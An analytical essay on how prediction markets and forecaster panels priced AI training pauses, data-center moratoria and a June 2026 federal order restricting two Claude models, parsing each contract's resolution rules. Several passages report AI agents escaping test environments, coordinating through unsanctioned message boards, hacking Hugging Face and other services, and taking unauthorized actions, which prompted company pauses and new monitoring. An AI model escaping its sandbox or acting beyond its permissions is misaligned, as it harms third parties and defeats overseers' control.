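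Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), which opened in March, accepted any safety reason but was stricter about what had to stop. It would resolve Yes if one of the three companies announced, before 2026, a pause of "all training runs above a certain size". The pause could be of any length, and the company could choose any size as the limit. Announcing a one-day pause on training anything larger than the company's largest model so far would therefore have counted, but announcing a year-long pause of half its large runs would not.

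The community prediction was 2.5% when 85 people had made forecasts, probably in 2025, and the middle half of the forecasts lay between 1% and 5%. A related question, on whether at least three frontier labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026, stood at 10%. Forecasters may have thought three companies more likely to act together than one alone because signing a statement is easier than stopping a training run. By some point in October 2025 or later, the forecast for a pause had dropped to 0.1%, the site's minimum. The deadline passed without an announcement.

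Manifold ran a copy of the question *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* that would resolve the same way as the original. Two undated snapshots of it survive, and their order is clear because volume can only grow. The price was 12% in the earlier one, with 57 traders and a volume of 9,225 mana, and 4% in the later one, with 59 traders and about 14,000 mana. Only two traders joined in between, so either some of the existing traders changed their minds or the two newcomers bet heavily.

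The related markets listed in each snapshot indicate roughly when it was taken. The 12% snapshot from Manifold lists a market, then at 27%, on whether a rival would match OpenAI's o1 model by the end of 2024. OpenAI released o1 that September, so the snapshot is probably from the last four months of the year. The 4% snapshot still lists a market on a safety incident before April 2025, so it may predate that month. If traders had kept assuming the same monthly chance of a pause, a 12% probability in late 2024 would not have fallen to 4% until about August 2025. If the 4% snapshot does predate April, traders had become more skeptical of a pause, and the shrinking time left explains only a small part of the decline.

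Kalshi's contract covers far more than Metaculus's question. Under the terms in *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind has "paused development or training on any model", or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. The pause doesn't have to be announced or meet a minimum length or size. The terms include a pause of all models above some number of parameters only as one example of what would count. That example is close to what Metaculus asked about.

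The market opened on December 19, 2024, and runs until January 1, 2027, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which has a February 2026 copy of the market's page. One Kalshi user found the question weird, saying that companies routinely pause development and delay releases over safety concerns. A delayed release isn't necessarily a pause in development, because the company can keep training the model in the meantime. But the user had a point about development, since four companies that run safety tests on their models will almost certainly stop work on something over two years because of a result they don't like.

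The price stayed low anyway, presumably because traders didn't expect Kalshi to count routine delays. The price depends on both the chance that a company pauses something and the chance that Kalshi counts it as a pause. A trader who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the four companies will hold up some work for safety reasons, but values a Yes share at 10 cents, must think Kalshi has only a one-in-eight chance of counting it. Another trader could reach the same 10 cents by thinking that pauses are rare and that Kalshi would count every one.

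ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) had a price of 10% on June 3, 2026, with $4 traded in the previous 24 hours. With 212 days left, that price implied a hazard rate of 0.18 per year. An undated copy of Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows 13%.

The amount of money in the market is uncertain. Kalshi's page listed a volume of $27,258 in February, but ClearMarket listed a cumulative total of only $5,019 in June. Kalshi may count each contract at the dollar it could pay, while ClearMarket counts what traders paid for it. Either way, the market was thin. The people best placed to correct the price also could not trade, because Kalshi bars employees of the four companies and anyone with material nonpublic information from this contract. Someone who knew in July that OpenAI was about to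 stop a training run would have broken the rules by buying Yes.

Manifold's large market on AI in 2026 includes an option for a capabilities pause "lasting at least a month involving frontier companies". Under the creator's clarification, frontier companies must agree not to advance capabilities, so neither a single company's pause nor a month without new models would be enough. No dated record of the option's price survives.

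A much smaller market, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25% with three traders and a volume of 120 mana. For it to resolve yes, a company must publicly announce a concrete step, such as halting the training of specific models or delaying a product, and give safety as the main reason. The company must also have a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion.

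### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training of any model that reached a capability threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. That month, the news site Semafor reported, Anthropic replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. A board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

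This should have made forecasters less confident of a pause under any of the wordings, because one of the companies named in the questions had given up the rule most likely to force it to stop and had said that stopping unilaterally was a mistake. The surviving Kalshi prices can't show whether traders reacted, because none dates from just before the change.

OpenAI still had such a rule. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, the company was committed to pausing development of any model that reached a risk level called "Critical", to give itself time to work on safeguards.

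### What the companies stopped

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI had also concluded that an unreleased model called Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, though it said Astra had played no part in the attack.

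The pause applied to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to earn higher scores. During the two weeks, OpenAI tightened security in its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

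OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two weeks ended. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test whether the new safeguards worked, as did other research and product work. In *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, a discussion that reproduces the company's statements on X, one reader said that OpenAI seemed to be pausing only some of its training, and only for two weeks.

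Still, Forlini noted that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. The New York Times podcast episode *OpenAI's Two-Week Pause* (2026) described it as the first known voluntary slowdown by a major lab. This is hard to reconcile with the Kalshi user's complaint that companies pause all the time. They may do so, but none had announced it in a form that a newspaper would call a pause.

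Anthropic at first said it didn't need to slow down, but around September 1 it disclosed that it had already paused some of its work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that, after incidents the company disclosed in July, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. For several weeks it also paused the higher-risk environments, or practice tasks, that it used for reinforcement learning on those models. Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and make its test environments harder to escape. Most training had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments were still off.

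Anthropic's pause had therefore probably begun, and may have been largely over, when the company told reporters it had no need to slow down. The pause may not contradict that statement, since Anthropic could stop some practice tasks without slowing its overall progress. But a forecaster following the news in mid-August would have thought that only one company had paused, when two had.

News reports also differed on the scope of the same pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". On its own, that suggests all training of those models stopped, whereas Axios describes a halt to the riskier tasks within one stage of training. If a contract depends on a newspaper's account, this difference could matter as much as what the company did.

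Neither pause kept new models off the market for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after disclosing the pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the model made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. So a question about a pause could resolve Yes in the same month that a company released its strongest model yet.

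Some people in the industry credited "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees, with causing the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes "a good first step" in an interview with Nolan, but wanted slowdowns that were predictable and verifiable across the leading companies. Slowdowns with published triggers would also be easier to forecast, because forecasters could estimate the chance of a trigger being met instead of guessing what a few executives would decide after an incident.

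### OpenAI's pause under three sets of rules

#### Metaculus: arguable

The Metaculus question expired more than seven months before OpenAI's disclosure, so the pause can't change its result. Suppose the same question had run until the end of 2026.

OpenAI is one of the named companies, it announced its two-week pause and cited safety, and a pause of any length counts. It is less clear that the pause covered "all training runs above a certain size", because OpenAI chose what to stop mainly by the stage of training and by whether it planned to release the model. If a very large run was still in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, the pause did not cover it.

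The argument for Yes would be that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller ones went ahead, which divides training by size. The company never gave a number for the dividing line, but the question didn't require one. Whether the hold covered one run or several could also matter. OpenAI's statement on X put "our largest planned frontier RL run" on hold, while Forlini quoted the company as referring to "runs". A hold on several runs looks more like a rule about size than a hold on one, which looks more like a decision about a project.

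The argument for No is that "all training runs" includes pretraining. The question also asks for an announcement that a company *is* pausing, and OpenAI's two-week pause had ended by the time the company announced it, although the hold was still in place. No seems the more natural reading, but a Metaculus administrator would have had to decide, and a forecaster who expected exactly this kind of pause could reasonably have given a probability well above 2.5%.

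#### Kalshi: Yes

Kalshi's wording raises few of these problems. The contract accepts a pause in training "any model", and OpenAI paused training on at least one. The contract doesn't require the paused run to be pretraining or to be a particular size. The pause also came after the contract was issued and before it expires.

OpenAI's motive is slightly less clear. The company described the pause as evidence that it was pacing its development, and it gave a model's "Critical" risk rating as one of its reasons. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and a skeptic could call the pause a security repair. Still, it would be strange for a contract about safety to exclude a halt to training after the models had hacked five services.

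Under the short version of the rules, Kalshi verifies the outcome from The New York Times, which used the words "Two-Week Pause" in the title of a podcast episode three days after the announcement. Under the full terms, Kalshi also accepts releases from the companies, so OpenAI's blog post should be enough even if a podcast is not.

If Kalshi's staff agreed, Kalshi would close the market early and pay $1 for each Yes share, ten times the June 3 price. No price dated after June 3 survives, so it isn't clear how far the price moved in August or whether Kalshi paid out.

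A Yes resolution would not prove that 10% had been a bad forecast, and it would be little evidence of whether traders had foreseen the pause. Some may have bought Yes because they expected a company to stop training after an accident, and others because they thought the terms were loose enough for almost anything to count.

#### Manifold's 2026 option: No

OpenAI's pause does not satisfy the Manifold option, because OpenAI had no agreement with another company. In its statement about the pause, OpenAI said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that it would act unilaterally in the meantime. The two-week pause was also shorter than a month. The hold on the largest run may have lasted longer, but OpenAI kept doing other research throughout.

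The Anthropic pause does not change the result, because neither of the two frontier companies that paused promised the other that it would stop improving its models. Both had stopped some of their training at about the same time, for similar reasons, and had endorsed a letter about coordinated pacing, which could look to outsiders like the beginning of an agreement. The market's creator reserves the right to use judgment on ambiguous options and plans to resolve the market around January 1, 2027.

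The outcome of Manifold's small market on "a major tech company" might depend on OpenAI's finances. OpenAI announced a concrete halt to the training of specific models, one of the examples in the criteria. But it was still preparing for a stock market listing, so it had no market capitalization in the usual sense. Unless the market's creator accepted a private valuation, the answer could depend on whether OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $50 billion.

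### A pause in cryptography research

Another halt, which became public in December, might fall under the broadest part of Kalshi's terms, "any other AI research". The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA feared that AI was getting close to breaking the encryption that protects the internet, and it wanted any further work limited to a small team in close contact with the agency.

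Reuters added dates three days later. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cryptography work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on November 30. The NSA was also considering permanent restrictions, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

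If the Kalshi market was still open, traders could have argued over whether this met its terms. Using AI to look for weaknesses in encryption may be research *with* AI rather than AI research. The terms also require a pause for safety reasons, and while protecting encryption is certainly a security reason, whether it is also a safety reason depends on how broadly one reads the word. The pause doesn't have to be voluntary, so it shouldn't matter that the reports differ on whether the companies had a free choice. The verb is "asked" in Faisal's headline and "told" in Wheatley's (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

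The contract's list of sources might cause more trouble than its definitions. As Faisal describes it, the Times story was about a request, which a company can refuse, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed it. Reuters reported that the companies had actually stopped, but the contract doesn't name Reuters as a source, so a trader could be right about what happened at the three companies and still lose.

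The cryptography halt wouldn't meet the Metaculus wording because it didn't stop any training run. It wouldn't meet the Manifold option either, because the companies hadn't agreed with each other to hold back capabilities. The table shows whether each pause would meet the wording as written, ignoring the Metaculus deadline. These are readings of the rules, not official resolutions.

| What stopped | Metaculus wording | Kalshi contract | Manifold 2026 option |
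|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold | Arguable, probably No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for several weeks | No | Yes | No |
| Several companies: AI cryptography research, after an NSA request | No | Arguable | No |

Under the Metaculus wording, Anthropic's training pause is a clearer No than OpenAI's because Anthropic selected environments by risk, regardless of the size of the run.

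Comparing the old forecasts directly is therefore risky. Metaculus's 2.5% and Kalshi's 10% could both have come from people with the same beliefs about AI companies. Someone who expected roughly what happened in 2026, with partial, temporary halts after accidents but no general stop to large runs, should have given Kalshi's event a much higher probability than Metaculus's.

### Polymarket's 40% in October

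On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted on X that there was a 40% chance Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. republished the post on its homepage with commentary for investors. *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) described Anthropic as one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, whose pause could affect chipmakers and data centers.

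With about three weeks left, a 40% chance implied a hazard rate of nearly 9 per year, or about one such pause every six weeks if that rate had lasted. This was almost fifty times the rate implied by Kalshi's price in June. Anthropic had paused some training only two months earlier, so a sharp rise in the odds of another pause was not absurd. But a rise of that size could also have come from a different definition of a pause, or from a few traders in a thin market.

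Neither the post nor 24/7 Wall St. gave the contract's rules, its trading volume or any event that had moved the price. 24/7 Wall St. argued that investors couldn't ignore the figure because traders had real money at risk, but without the volume, readers can't tell whether that meant millions of dollars or a few hundred. The post appears to be the only surviving record of the contract, so how the contract settled is also unknown.

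The contract's rules matter more here than the missing volume. In early September, some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still off. If they stayed off and the contract counted any pause in force during October, Yes should have traded close to a dollar. If the contract required Anthropic to stop all its training, 40% would have been surprisingly high for a company that had never announced a full stop and weeks earlier had resumed most of its work. A price in between would make sense if the contract required a new but partial pause, or if traders weren't sure what it required.

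The halt in Anthropic's cryptography research also dates from October, but it doesn't explain the price. Reuters didn't report it until December. Even if a trader had known about it earlier, it probably wouldn't have counted under a contract on whether "Anthropic pauses AI training", because stopping one line of research is not the same as pausing training. It might have counted under Kalshi's broader terms.

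## Markets on data-center moratoria and on the June 2026 order against two Claude models

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were halting some of their training, governments in the United States imposed two binding restrictions on the AI industry. New York stopped issuing certain permits for large data centers, and the federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from a model it had released three days earlier. Traders had been betting on data-center moratoria for months before New York acted, but markets on the federal order opened only after it was issued.

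### A moratorium "anywhere in the United States"

Polymarket opened the market *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* on December 17, 2025. It resolves Yes if, by the end of 2026, a bill becomes law that prohibits or suspends approvals for new AI data centers, or for major expansions, "anywhere in the United States". A moratorium on all data centers also counts. A signed bill counts regardless of when the moratorium starts or whether a court blocks it.

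The price was 25.5% in mid-March 2026, according to PolyPulse, a site that tracks Polymarket. The site also followed four wallets it regarded as "smart money". They had put in $592 in total and were split almost evenly between Yes and No.

Orrery recorded a price of 81 cents on April 24, up 33 points in a week. Most of that rise seems to have come in a single day around April 22, when the price went from about 48 cents to 85.

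The reason appeared to be Maine, where the legislature passed a bill that month to bar state agencies and municipalities, until November 1, 2027, from approving data centers that use 20 megawatts or more. JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026) reported the vote. If the governor had signed the bill, the market would have resolved Yes with little room for argument, but she vetoed it because it didn't exempt a particular project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The House had passed the bill by 79 votes to 62, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

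Traders were more confident after the Maine veto than they had been before it. Struct's list of trades shows Yes shares trading at 91 to 95 cents in mid-May, mostly in lots worth less than $100. If the price had depended on Maine, it should have fallen back toward its March level.

### Whether county pauses counted

The most likely explanation is that traders thought the event had already happened. By mid-May, Polymarket's page for the market carried a short unsigned summary, probably machine-written, that attributed the price to local moratoria. It cited an 18-month pause in Manitowoc County and a 60-day restriction in Durham, and said such measures "directly satisfy the resolution criteria". Another version mentioned Maine's veto but said local measures kept the market "firmly tilted toward Yes".

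Neither summary was a ruling by Polymarket, and their facts should be treated with some caution. One put the number of jurisdictions with pauses at more than 100, but the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 local moratoria in late July, according to S&P Global. If a single county's pause could settle the market, either number would be enough.

The rules support both readings. "Anywhere in the United States" sets no minimum size for the jurisdiction, and the rules don't require a state or federal law. But they refer to a "bill" and its "signing", and county boards usually pass ordinances or resolutions. The primary source for the outcome is "official information from the US Government", an unlikely source for a decision by Manitowoc County, though the rules also allow credible news reports.

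A narrower contract on Kalshi gives a rough idea of how much the Polymarket price depended on local measures. It pays out only if a statewide moratorium becomes law before 2027, and CoinRithm's *Will any state enact a data center moratorium in 2026?* listed it at 54% in June. Suppose traders on both exchanges agreed about the states, and let a be the chance that Polymarket would accept a local moratorium. Polymarket's contract then pays out if local measures count, or if they don't but a state passes a law:

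0.93 = a + (1 − a) × 0.54, so a ≈ 0.85.

This estimate is rough because Polymarket's 93% dates from mid-May and Kalshi's 54% from June. The Kalshi contract had 10 cents of trading in the previous 24 hours, and its displayed price of 54% was above the best offer to sell, at 52 cents. It also seems to have opened on June 4, the day New York's legislature passed a moratorium bill, so a state law probably looked less likely than 54% in mid-May. If the chance was 30% then, traders on Polymarket must have been 90% sure that local measures would count.

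The market price is therefore very weak evidence of how quickly governments would adopt moratoria. Converting 93% into a hazard rate gives about 4 per year, but that figure doesn't measure the rate of adoption if most traders were betting on how Polymarket would interpret pauses that had already begun.

Yes shares could sell for 93 cents even if the event had already happened, because buyers risked losing a dispute and had to wait for their money. A trader who paid 93 cents in mid-May and collected a dollar at the end of December would earn about 12% a year, which is an attractive return only if the risk is small.

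Traders could also have tried to settle the market early by proposing a Yes outcome, but that required the usual $750 bond. The largest purchase of Yes shares in Struct's list from mid-May cost $311 and would have earned about $25 if the market resolved Yes. Few people would risk $750 to collect $25 a few months sooner unless they were nearly certain of the result, so the market staying open is only weak evidence that local moratoria didn't count.

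On May 12, Hill County, outside Dallas, approved a one-year moratorium on new data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). Polymarket's market on whether an AI data center moratorium would pass before 2027 was still active on June 12, the last date on which its status is on record, with 260 traders, according to Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* The market was small, and Struct put its total volume at $38,162. That is less than the $50,534 on Polymarket's own page in May, so the two sites must count trades differently.

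### New York pauses without passing a bill

New York came closer than Maine to an undisputed moratorium, and then took a route that the market's rules don't mention. On June 4 its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. She had told reporters in May, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium." Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry.

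On July 14 Hochul signed an executive order that paused state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) called it the country's first statewide moratorium on hyperscale data centers, very large facilities that house thousands of servers. Hochul said the state had 30 applications pending and that the size of the projects had helped persuade her. By October she had made the pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

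The order suspends approvals for new data centers in part of the United States, which is in substance what the Polymarket question describes. But Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, noted that the legislature had passed a bill and the governor "decided to act on her own". Because an executive order is not a bill, the country's first statewide moratorium does not satisfy the Polymarket question on a strict reading. The Kalshi contract has the same problem, because its rules require legislation to become binding law.

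Two headlines could have misled traders who read no further. JURIST reported in its headline that Maine had passed a moratorium, which never took effect, and Davis Polk, a law firm, used "enacts" for an order that no legislature had voted on. Both articles explained the details correctly. Polymarket's rules allow a consensus of credible reporting to settle the question, so loosely worded headlines pose more of a risk than they would if only official texts counted.

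Manifold had a question on whether Hochul would sign the legislature's bill by the end of the year. CoinRithm's *Will Gov. Hochul sign New York's data center moratorium (S10642/A11560) into law* showed it at 50% in June with no forecasters, so 50% was presumably the starting price. The question was still a good one, because someone who believed what Hochul said in May would have been wrong about a pause but, so far, right about the bill.

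The bill could still affect how both markets resolve. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that lawmakers rallied on December 2 for stricter data-center legislation that was on its way to the governor's desk. If that legislation still contains the moratorium passed in June, and Hochul signs it by December 31, Polymarket's question resolves Yes on any reading, and so does Kalshi's. If she signs in January, both contracts will have expired.

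### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access for foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from its American customers too.

All the Polymarket contracts on record that mention this order came after it. Numbers in their web addresses suggest they were created on June 13. Traders had bet on an earlier clash between Anthropic and the government through markets on the company's valuation. When the government labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, the price of a contract on a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76% and then recovered to 83%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. A trader who expected the government to go further could have bet against the valuation,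 but that is a poor way to bet on an access order, since investors might disregard the order as they had the label.

So there is no earlier probability to score. Someone has to think of an event before anyone can create a market on it. Market creators had written questions about statutes, treaties and voluntary pauses because people had publicly demanded those for years, but few people had demanded that the government cut off foreigners' access to a released model.

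After the order, traders were mostly interested in when the model would be restored. Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 26?* lists prices from about June 15 for several deadlines. Traders put the chance of a return at 57% by June 22 and 76% by July 1. Prices for the earlier deadlines were erratic, at 5% for June 15 and 28% for both June 16 and June 17. Taken literally, they imply a 23% chance that access would return on June 16 and no chance that it would return on June 17. Only about $800 had been traded on the June 16 deadline and $1,200 on the June 17 deadline, so traders had little reason to correct the prices.

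June 22 passed without a restoration and optimism faded, but several prices jumped on June 24. The figures below come from Orrery's *Will Claude Fable 5 be restored for US customers by June 30?*, which gives each price and its recent change, apparently over 24 hours. The earlier prices are calculated from those two numbers.

| Access restored by | Previous price | June 24 | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|
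| June 26 | 26.5% | 25% | $160,300 |
| July 1 | 28% | 65% | $134,000 |
| July 31 | 68% | 91% | $32,000 |
| August 31 | 75% | 93% | $27,800 |
| December 31 | 86% | 96% | $27,800 |

Before the jump, traders thought there was a 14% chance that Americans would go without the model for the rest of the year. Afterward they put it at 4%.

The change in the first two rows is more peculiar. The June 26 price fell slightly while the others rose, although it should have risen too if traders had simply become more hopeful. The implied chance of a return between June 27 and July 1 rose from 1.5% to 40%, so buyers seem to have expected a return in those few days.

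Prices alone can't show whether someone inside Anthropic or the government knew about a planned date, because a news report or a remark by an official would have produced the same trading pattern.

That confidence had faded by June 30, when a contract that expired on July 3 had fallen to about 24 cents. The July 1 contract should have been worth no more than that, since its deadline was earlier. A day later, Orrery recorded the July 3 contract at 99 cents, up 74.9 points. Anthropic had presumably restored access by then, or announced that it was about to.

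The people who bought on June 24 were therefore right or very nearly right, although most other traders came to doubt them over the following week. A well-informed insider with plenty of money would have had every reason to keep buying at 24 cents, and in a market this size that would have pushed the price back up. The lack of a recovery is therefore slight evidence against such an insider. But an insider might have known only that officials were aiming for the end of June, and have been as nervous as everyone else when nothing had happened by the 30th.

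Judged by this single outcome, the June 24 prices for July 1 and for the end of July were good forecasts, and the June 30 price was a bad one. The price swings are more informative. The July 1 contract went from 76% to 28% to 65%, then to 24% or less, though its deadline never changed. Traders had no precedent for the government's order and had to guess at negotiations they couldn't see.

### Access restored and order lifted are different events

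The contracts in the table resolve Yes when customers in the United States get the model back. A restoration that still excludes some customers because of their nationality counts, according to Struct's *Claude Fable 5 restored for US customers by…?* Anthropic could therefore have satisfied them all while obeying the June 12 directive, by checking its users' nationality and serving only Americans. The price of 99 cents on July 1 shows that Americans were getting Fable 5 back, but not that the government had backed down.

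Polymarket had separate contracts on whether the directive would be lifted or loosened. They would resolve Yes if President Trump, the US government or Anthropic officially announced that the directive had been rescinded, waived or changed so that it no longer required Anthropic to block all non-US nationals. A change that left only some countries blocked would be enough. These contracts were much more useful than the others for estimating how long a binding restriction on a frontier model lasts.

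Few people traded on the June 2026 order against two Claude models. By June 14, one contract had attracted 14 traders and $334, according to Struct, while another, on restored access, had passed $30,000. During about two hours of early trading on whether the government would lift the ban by July 1, buyers paid 20 to 42 cents for Yes and 45 to 80 cents for No. Those prices imply probabilities from 20% to 55%. Struct lists purchases of $1 to $10, so any of these prices could reflect one person's opinion.

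The money went to markets on when Fable 5 would return because traders who used it at work cared about the date and could check for themselves whether it was back. The legal status of a directive to one company is harder to follow, but a forecaster would need to know it to judge whether the next such order would last two weeks or two years.

### What the two restrictions stopped

Neither measure paused frontier training. New York's order held up data-center permits in one state, and a company could still build in another or train its next model in existing data centers. The June 12 directive limited who could use finished models, and the contracts' descriptions of it don't suggest that Anthropic had to stop training new ones. Neither measure would therefore make any question about limits on training resolve Yes.

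Both measures were binding and came quickly. Hochul ruled out a flat moratorium in May and imposed one in July. Anthropic received an order to restrict Fable 5 three days after releasing it. In both cases the executive branch acted without waiting for a vote, so the usual reasons for giving AI legislation low odds, such as crowded calendars and vetoes, were of little help. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that Congress would pass nothing in June and still have failed to anticipate that month's order.

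The real-money contracts on federal AI law require a bill, so they exclude directives like this one. Metaculus's question about a new federal safety requirement accepts executive orders, but its forecast was only 21% six weeks after the directive, so forecasters evidently didn't think an order to one company about foreign access counted. They were probably right, given the question's wording. As a result, the main forecasting questions on federal AI rules didn't cover that year's most forceful federal intervention against a frontier model.

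## Estimates from forecaster panels and individual analysts

No market on the June 12 order existed before the government issued it, but a panel of AI experts had answered a closely related question in a survey that closed two days earlier. The survey asked when a government would restrict the release of an AI model. Panel organizers can ask conditional questions and collect reasons along with the numbers, but panelists usually answer once and don't revise their answers when the news changes.

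### The AI Pathways workshop

In the weeks after the open letter of March 2023, Metaculus and the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The roughly 20 participants were Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, and specialists in AI or AI policy. On average, only five or six of them answered each question. When Metaculus published the medians that May, it warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". With five answers, the median is the third-highest, so one participant's absence could have moved it by several points.

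The organizers began with four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI had improved and how much companies and countries had cooperated. In "The Pause Perdures", laws and social norms keep AI at about the level of GPT-5. In "Gatekeeper", an international organization controls the only superintelligent system, and a global agreement stops anyone from building a rival. The other two scenarios end in a shrinking human population and human extinction, respectively. The experts listed and ranked developments that could push the world toward each scenario. The organizers and experts then looked for US policies and company agreements relevant to the top twenty or so developments, and wrote forecasting questions about those policies and agreements.

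This method produced questions about policies that the participants thought were important, whether or not any government was considering them. The participants gave a 7% chance that a rule requiring chips to run firmware that tracks their use would be enforced by 2028. They gave a 15% chance to US restrictions on computing capacity by 2027, and the same chance to required reporting of large training runs by 2026. Another policy, meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, was a ban on AI models calling themselves through their own programming interfaces. The participants gave this ban a 7% chance by 2027, but thought it would reduce risk more than most of the other policies.

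#### The reporting forecast

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the reporting requirement less than six months later. The accuracy of the 15% forecast depends on the exact question, but Metaculus published only a short description of it, without resolution criteria. If a requirement at any time before 2026 was enough, the answer was Yes and the forecast's Brier score is 0.72, much worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. If the requirement had to be in force when 2026 began, the answer was No, because President Trump had revoked the order, and the score is 0.02.

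The first reading fits the description better. Executive orders don't appear in the reasons published from the workshop, so the participants may not have considered them.

#### A promise by three companies

The participants thought voluntary restraint was much more likely. They gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027 to limit the development or deployment of their models' capabilities.

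On a generous reading, companies may already have made a joint commitment to constrain development. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. But Metaculus users later gave a similar public question a 10% probability, so the site had evidently not counted the Seoul promises toward that question. Each company could also choose its own thresholds, and signing did not stop any training runs.

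#### If a disaster comes first

Participants repeatedly raised the idea of a "warning shot", an accident that frightens people into accepting policies they would otherwise reject. "The Pause Perdures" includes one in its story, in which terrorists in 2026 use a model like GPT-5 to hack and blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads the United States to seek a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and China complies to keep its supply of AI chips.

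Consistent with this belief, the participants put the chance of US limits on computation for training AI by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. They also thought such a catastrophe 80% likely by 2030, but the definition required only a disaster that led a senior official of the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France to express concern in public.

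These answers don't quite fit with the 15% for restrictions on computing capacity by 2027. If catastrophes arrive at a constant rate, 80% by 2030 means about a 33% chance before 2025. The overall chance of limits by 2025 is then

0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10% ≈ 17%,

which is higher than the 15% for a deadline two years later. The two questions may have described different restrictions, or different groups of five or six people may have answered them. A gap of two points means little with groups this small.

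The events of 2026 partly test the idea. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through unsanctioned message boards, and another OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Australia's public healthcare system, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The hack drew mass attention and started a worldwide debate about oversight. Companies paused some training within weeks. Congress had passed no law in response by early December, but a few months is too short a time to conclude that it won't.

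### Barnett's case that a pause could last

Matthew Barnett, whose Manifold market on training restrictions opened the same year, was much less sure that restrictions were unlikely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, published in September 2023, he put the chance of long-lasting legal restrictions on advanced AI at 10% to 50%. To count, the restrictions had to have no fixed end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with a world without regulation. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per subjective hour.

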